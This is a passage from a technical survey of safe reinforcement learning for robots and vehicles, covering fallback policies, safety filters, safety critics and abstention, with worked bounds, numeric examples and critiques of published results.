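A designer may instead know a policy that changes the state only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) builds the LoBiSaRL algorithm on such a policy. The dynamics are unknown and random, and after each action the learner finds out only whether that action was safe, for example from a human observer.

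The safety model is the one from SPO-LF, which scores each state-action pair by a weighted sum of known features. The increasing function now maps this score to the probability that the action is safe. The features are Lipschitz, so the score is too, with Lipschitz constant C.

Let x_t be the distance between the learner's action at time t and the cautious policy's action in the same state. Wachi and colleagues assume that the state moves by at most d̄ + η·x_t in one step, where d̄ is the most it can move under the cautious policy. They also assume that the cautious action changes by at most L_c times the change in state. From one step to the next,

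- the state changes by at most d̄ + η·x_t, and
- the action changes by at most x_t + L_c·(d̄ + η·x_t) + x_{t+1}.

The second line goes from the learner's action to the cautious one, on to the next cautious action, and from there to the learner's next action. Let K = 1 + L_c. Adding up these changes over the remaining N steps shows that the score can fall by at most

C · [K·d̄·N + (2 + K·η) · (sum of all deviations x)].

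The original bound is slightly tighter for the first and last steps. It limits only how far one trajectory can travel, and this distance limit grows in proportion to time. The bound has no factor like L_f^t because it does not compare two trajectories that could separate. However, it falls even if the learner copies the cautious policy exactly.

For example, let C = 0.5, K = 1, d̄ = 0.1, η = 1 and N = 50, and suppose every action must be safe with at least 99.9% probability. With the logistic function, this requires a score of at least 6.9. The cautious policy alone can lower the score by 2.5, so the learner has to start at 9.4 or more. Under Wachi and colleagues' assumptions, the score cannot exceed the square root of the number of features, which is 10 for 100 features. Even if it starts at the maximum, the learner can deviate by a total of only about 0.4 over the 50 steps. A 99.9% chance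 of safety at each step gives only about a 95% chance that the whole episode is safe.

At each step, LoBiSaRL keeps only the actions that would leave a high enough score if the learner followed the cautious policy from then on, and takes the one closest to the action it would choose for reward. It computes two lower bounds on the current score and uses the higher. The first extends the known score of the starting state by the Lipschitz argument and works before there is much data. The second comes from the fitted weights and improves with experience.

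Wachi and colleagues prove that, as long as the score condition holds, all remaining actions in the episode are safe with high probability, even during learning. The guarantee therefore requires an action that meets the condition.

The assumption about d̄ is hard to satisfy for fast vehicles. Wachi and colleagues do not assume that a safe action always exists, pointing out that no driver has one 1 m from a wall at 100 km/h. But a car at that speed moves 28 m in the next second even if the cautious policy takes over, and d̄ has to allow for that distance unless the designer rules out such speeds from the start.

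They tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with episodes of 50 steps. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and the learner started with 10 safety samples:

| Method | Reward, relative to ignoring safety | Average number of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
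| Checks only the current action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The most informative comparison is with the method that checks only the current action, because both methods use the same kind of safety model. Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward from 0.86 to 0.76. The test favoured both methods, because Wachi and colleagues generated the safety values from the kind of model that both assume.

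### A fallback policy with learned dynamics

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a known policy, but lets the learned policy differ greatly from it. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, switches control to the known policy before the robot uses up a safety budget. SOOPER learns a dynamics model to decide when to switch, so it is not model-free.

The constraint limits the expected discounted sum of costs in an episode to d. Before each action, SOOPER adds the costs so far to a cautious prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. If the total is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy. For example, if d is 5 and the costs so far are 2, the robot takes the action when the predicted further cost is 2.5 but uses the fallback policy when it is 3.5.

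The prediction comes from a critic trained inside the learned model, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. SOOPER also trains the reward-seeking policy inside the model. Each simulated episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. This rewards the policy for finding routes that earn more without triggering the fallback.

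Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every training episode satisfies the budget on expected cost. The total reward lost during learning also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Such a budget can still permit some collisions, whereas LoBiSaRL's guarantee covers every action.

The proof requires Lipschitz dynamics, a bounded Gaussian-process norm, Gaussian noise and a well-calibrated model. The fallback's future cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A fallback trained only near its usual route may not meet this condition in states that a learner exploring more widely would visit.

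The penalty in the theorem is also very large. Its weight is

C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, β sets the confidence level, σ is the size of the noise and C̄ is at least the largest cost per step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a single step, although the true cost can be at most 1.

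In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks provided the uncertainty estimate. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on five simulated tasks, where the fallback policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, and on a pole-balancing task with camera images. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, with a fallback policy from a simple simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the fallback's reward and stayed within the budget. The reported costs are averages, so they do not show that every drive was free of collisions.

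### Growing a set of safe policies

SOOPER builds on ActSafe, which also learns a dynamics model but uses it to decide which complete policies are safe. ActSafe starts with at least one policy known to satisfy the cost limit d. Let P(π′) be the highest expected cost of a safe policy π′ under any model that fits the data. A new policy π joins the safe set if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

for some π′ already in the set. D limits how much more π could cost than π′. If Δ is the difference between their actions in a state, each of the T steps in an episode adds at most

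L_cost · Δ + T · C_max · L_f · Δ/σ

to D, where L_cost is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, C_max is the largest cost per step and σ is the size of the random noise in the dynamics. The first term is the immediate change in cost. The second allows for the different states that the new action may lead to. If the expected next states are close together compared with the noise, the two policies reach nearly the same distribution of states. Noise therefore makes D smaller, just as averaging over noise made a value function less steep.

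This rule is extremely strict for long episodes, because the second term grows with the square of T when summed over the episode. With T = 100, σ = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, D is about 100,000 times Δ. If the old policy's cost is 1 below the limit, the new policy's actions can differ from the old policy's by only about 0.00001. New data also enlarge the safe set by narrowing the range of plausible models, which lowers P(π′) and leaves more room below the limit.

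ActSafe spends its first episodes on the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, then starts to maximise reward. As and colleagues state that, under their assumptions, the algorithm is safe throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. For high-dimensional tasks with camera images, they use a practical version and claim significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods, but not zero. Wendl and colleagues object that a learner can perform arbitrarily badly at its task during the first stage. SOOPER avoids this by pursuing reward and information together.

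### A local model of each action

A safety filter needs to know how an action affects safety, which may be much simpler than how it affects the whole state. Dalal and colleagues introduced a linear safety layer for this purpose in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). A network learns from recorded transitions how sensitive the next safety margin is to each part of the action. In the notation used here, the prediction is

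next margin ≈ g(s) + w(s) · a,

where w(s) is the list of sensitivities. If the proposed action a₀ gives a negative prediction −q, the smallest correction that raises it to zero is

a = a₀ + q · w(s)/‖w(s)‖².

For example, suppose the margin is 0.3 and each unit of throttle lowers it by 0.5. Full throttle, a₀ = 1, gives a predicted margin of −0.2. The formula reduces the throttle to 0.6, which brings the predicted margin to zero. The formula takes almost no computation, but it handles only one binding constraint at a time.

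The safety layer guarantees safety only if the linear model's error is bounded. Suppose the model's prediction and slope are correct at a₀, and the true slope has Lipschitz constant H in the action. The prediction after a correction of size r is off by at most H·r²/2, so halving the correction quarters this bound. A one-step margin can also give no warning while there is still room to stop, as with the braking car. Braking barely changes the car's position in the next fraction of a second, so w(s) is nearly zero.

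In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) replace the one-step margin with a critic that predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps. They label each recorded state by whether the robot fell within H steps. The loss function also penalises steep gradients and discourages sudden drops in the score of safe states.

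The filter limits how fast the score may fall. With their published settings, the score may lose at most half of its excess over 0.5 in one step, so a score of 0.9 must stay at or above 0.7. If the proposed action would break this rule by an amount q, the correction is

q · v/(‖v‖² + σ²/λ),

where v is the gradient of the predicted score with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement among five critics, and λ is 1,000. The extra term in the denominator mainly matters when the critic is nearly flat. Suppose q = 0.2 and ‖v‖ = 0.01. Without the term, the action would have to change by 20 units, probably far beyond the robot's limits. With σ = 0.5 it changes by 5.7 units, but this removes less than a third of the predicted shortfall. The filter therefore relaxes its constraint when the critics disagree, and the robot relies on the critics' pessimistic average to raise the alarm earlier.

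Ju and colleagues compare two forms of the critic. A state-only critic scores states, so the filter needs a model to predict where an action will lead. They use the simulator's standard dynamics as that model. A state-action critic scores the action directly and learns the effects of the real dynamics from recorded transitions.

Ju and colleagues trained the state-only and state-action critics on flat ground and tested them on uneven ground with strong pushes. In one run, the state-only filter made unnecessary corrections because it predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, while the score of the state the robot actually reached stayed near 1. A wrong model could also make the filter miss a real danger. The state-action critic performed clearly better under these pushes. When random noise disturbed the robot's actions instead, the state-action critic was slightly better at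 low noise levels, but the state-only critic was better when noise was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic taking the noisy action directly as an input.

They also compared the state-action critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor that treats roughly the last 100 ms before a fall as unsafe:

| | Flat: new critic | Flat: SafeFall | Uneven: new critic | Uneven: SafeFall |
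|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |
| Reported accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer falls, but it raised more false alarms. The accuracy figures do not fit the other rows, because a critic that misclassifies 8% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones should be at least 92% accurate.

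The best horizon in the tests was 25 steps, or half a second, although the paper's list of settings gives 5. A horizon of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and the filter too cautious. With the filter, the simulated robot fell less often than with ordinary training or with a neural barrier function. These results have no formal guarantee. The critic needs examples of falls to learn from. The method can make a robot safer after training in a simulator, but it doesn't keep the robot safe during that training.

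### Training on the action the robot executed

Once a filter changes actions, every step has both an action the policy proposed and an action the robot executed. The critic must learn from the executed action, because that action caused the recorded outcome.

Suppose a rover's policy selects a speed of 2 m/s near a ledge, and the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, which keeps the rover safe. If the training data pair this outcome with the selected speed instead of the actual speed, the critic learns to rate 2 m/s as safe near the ledge. This error is largest where the filter has prevented the most accidents. As training continues, the critic's score for 2 m/s rises until the filter stops intervening and the rover drives off the ledge.

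Recording the executed action removes this error, but the replay data still has the kind of gap described earlier, because the rover never tries 2 m/s near the ledge. Ju and colleagues reduce a related problem by keeping old failures in a separate buffer, so they stay in the training data as the robot improves. With their settings, 80% of each training batch comes from this buffer.

This makes the critic's scores pessimistic, so they are not literal probabilities. If 5% of the robot's actual states lead to a fall, raising that share to 80% in the training data multiplies the odds of a fall by 76. A critic that fits those data perfectly would predict a risk of about 43% for a state whose true risk is 1%, before any other adjustments.

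Training also has to account for the filter. Otherwise the policy is credited with rewards that the filter's actions earned, and nothing discourages it from proposing dangerous actions. Ju and colleagues therefore store both the proposed and the filtered action, and penalise the policy for the squared distance between its average action and the filtered one. This reduces the number of interventions. It also keeps the corrections small, which makes the filter's linear approximation more accurate.

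### Permission to do nothing

A learner without a trusted policy for unfamiliar situations may still be able to decline to act. In the setting introduced earlier from Liaw and Plaut, the learner either follows an existing policy on each input or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1, and the reward for doing so is positive at the familiar origin.

Their algorithm sets a trusted radius of ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the trusted region into small cubes and averages the rewards it has received in each one. It abstains permanently in a cube once

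average reward + statistical error + L · √n · w < 0,

where n is the number of input variables and w is the side length of a cube. The last term is the most that the reward can vary within the cube. Suppose the average in a cube is −0.8 and the variation term is 0.05. If the statistical error is 0.9, the total is positive and the learner keeps acting. When more data reduce the error to 0.6, the total is −0.15 and the learner stops.

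Inside the trusted region, the algorithm therefore acts until it has evidence of harm, whereas the m/L certificate requires evidence of safety before each action. The radius R limits the loss from any single trial to L·R, because the reward is positive at the origin and falls at a rate of at most L. With T = 10,000 and L = 1, this limit is a little over 9.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret grows at most in proportion to

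T^{(n+1)/(n+2)} · (ln T)^{n+1} + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

ignoring constants that depend on L, the noise and n. The first term covers trials and abstentions inside the region. The second covers good opportunities missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

This can take a very long time. The power of T is 2/3 with one input variable and 11/12 with ten. With two variables and 10,000 rounds, the trusted region contains about 27,000 cubes, so the learner can't visit them all. If distant inputs are common, the second term can also be close to T. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility result shows that some term like it is unavoidable.

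The guarantee limits total expected regret but still allows harmful actions along the way. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their setting is irreparable only over a fixed number of rounds, because enough later rounds can outweigh any finite loss. Their learner's actions also don't affect its later inputs, so the theorem does not cover a rover that drives into a crater and cannot get out. Abstaining may also be unsafe for a moving robot. A drone that stops sending motor commands will fall, so it needs a fallback policy that keeps it in the air.
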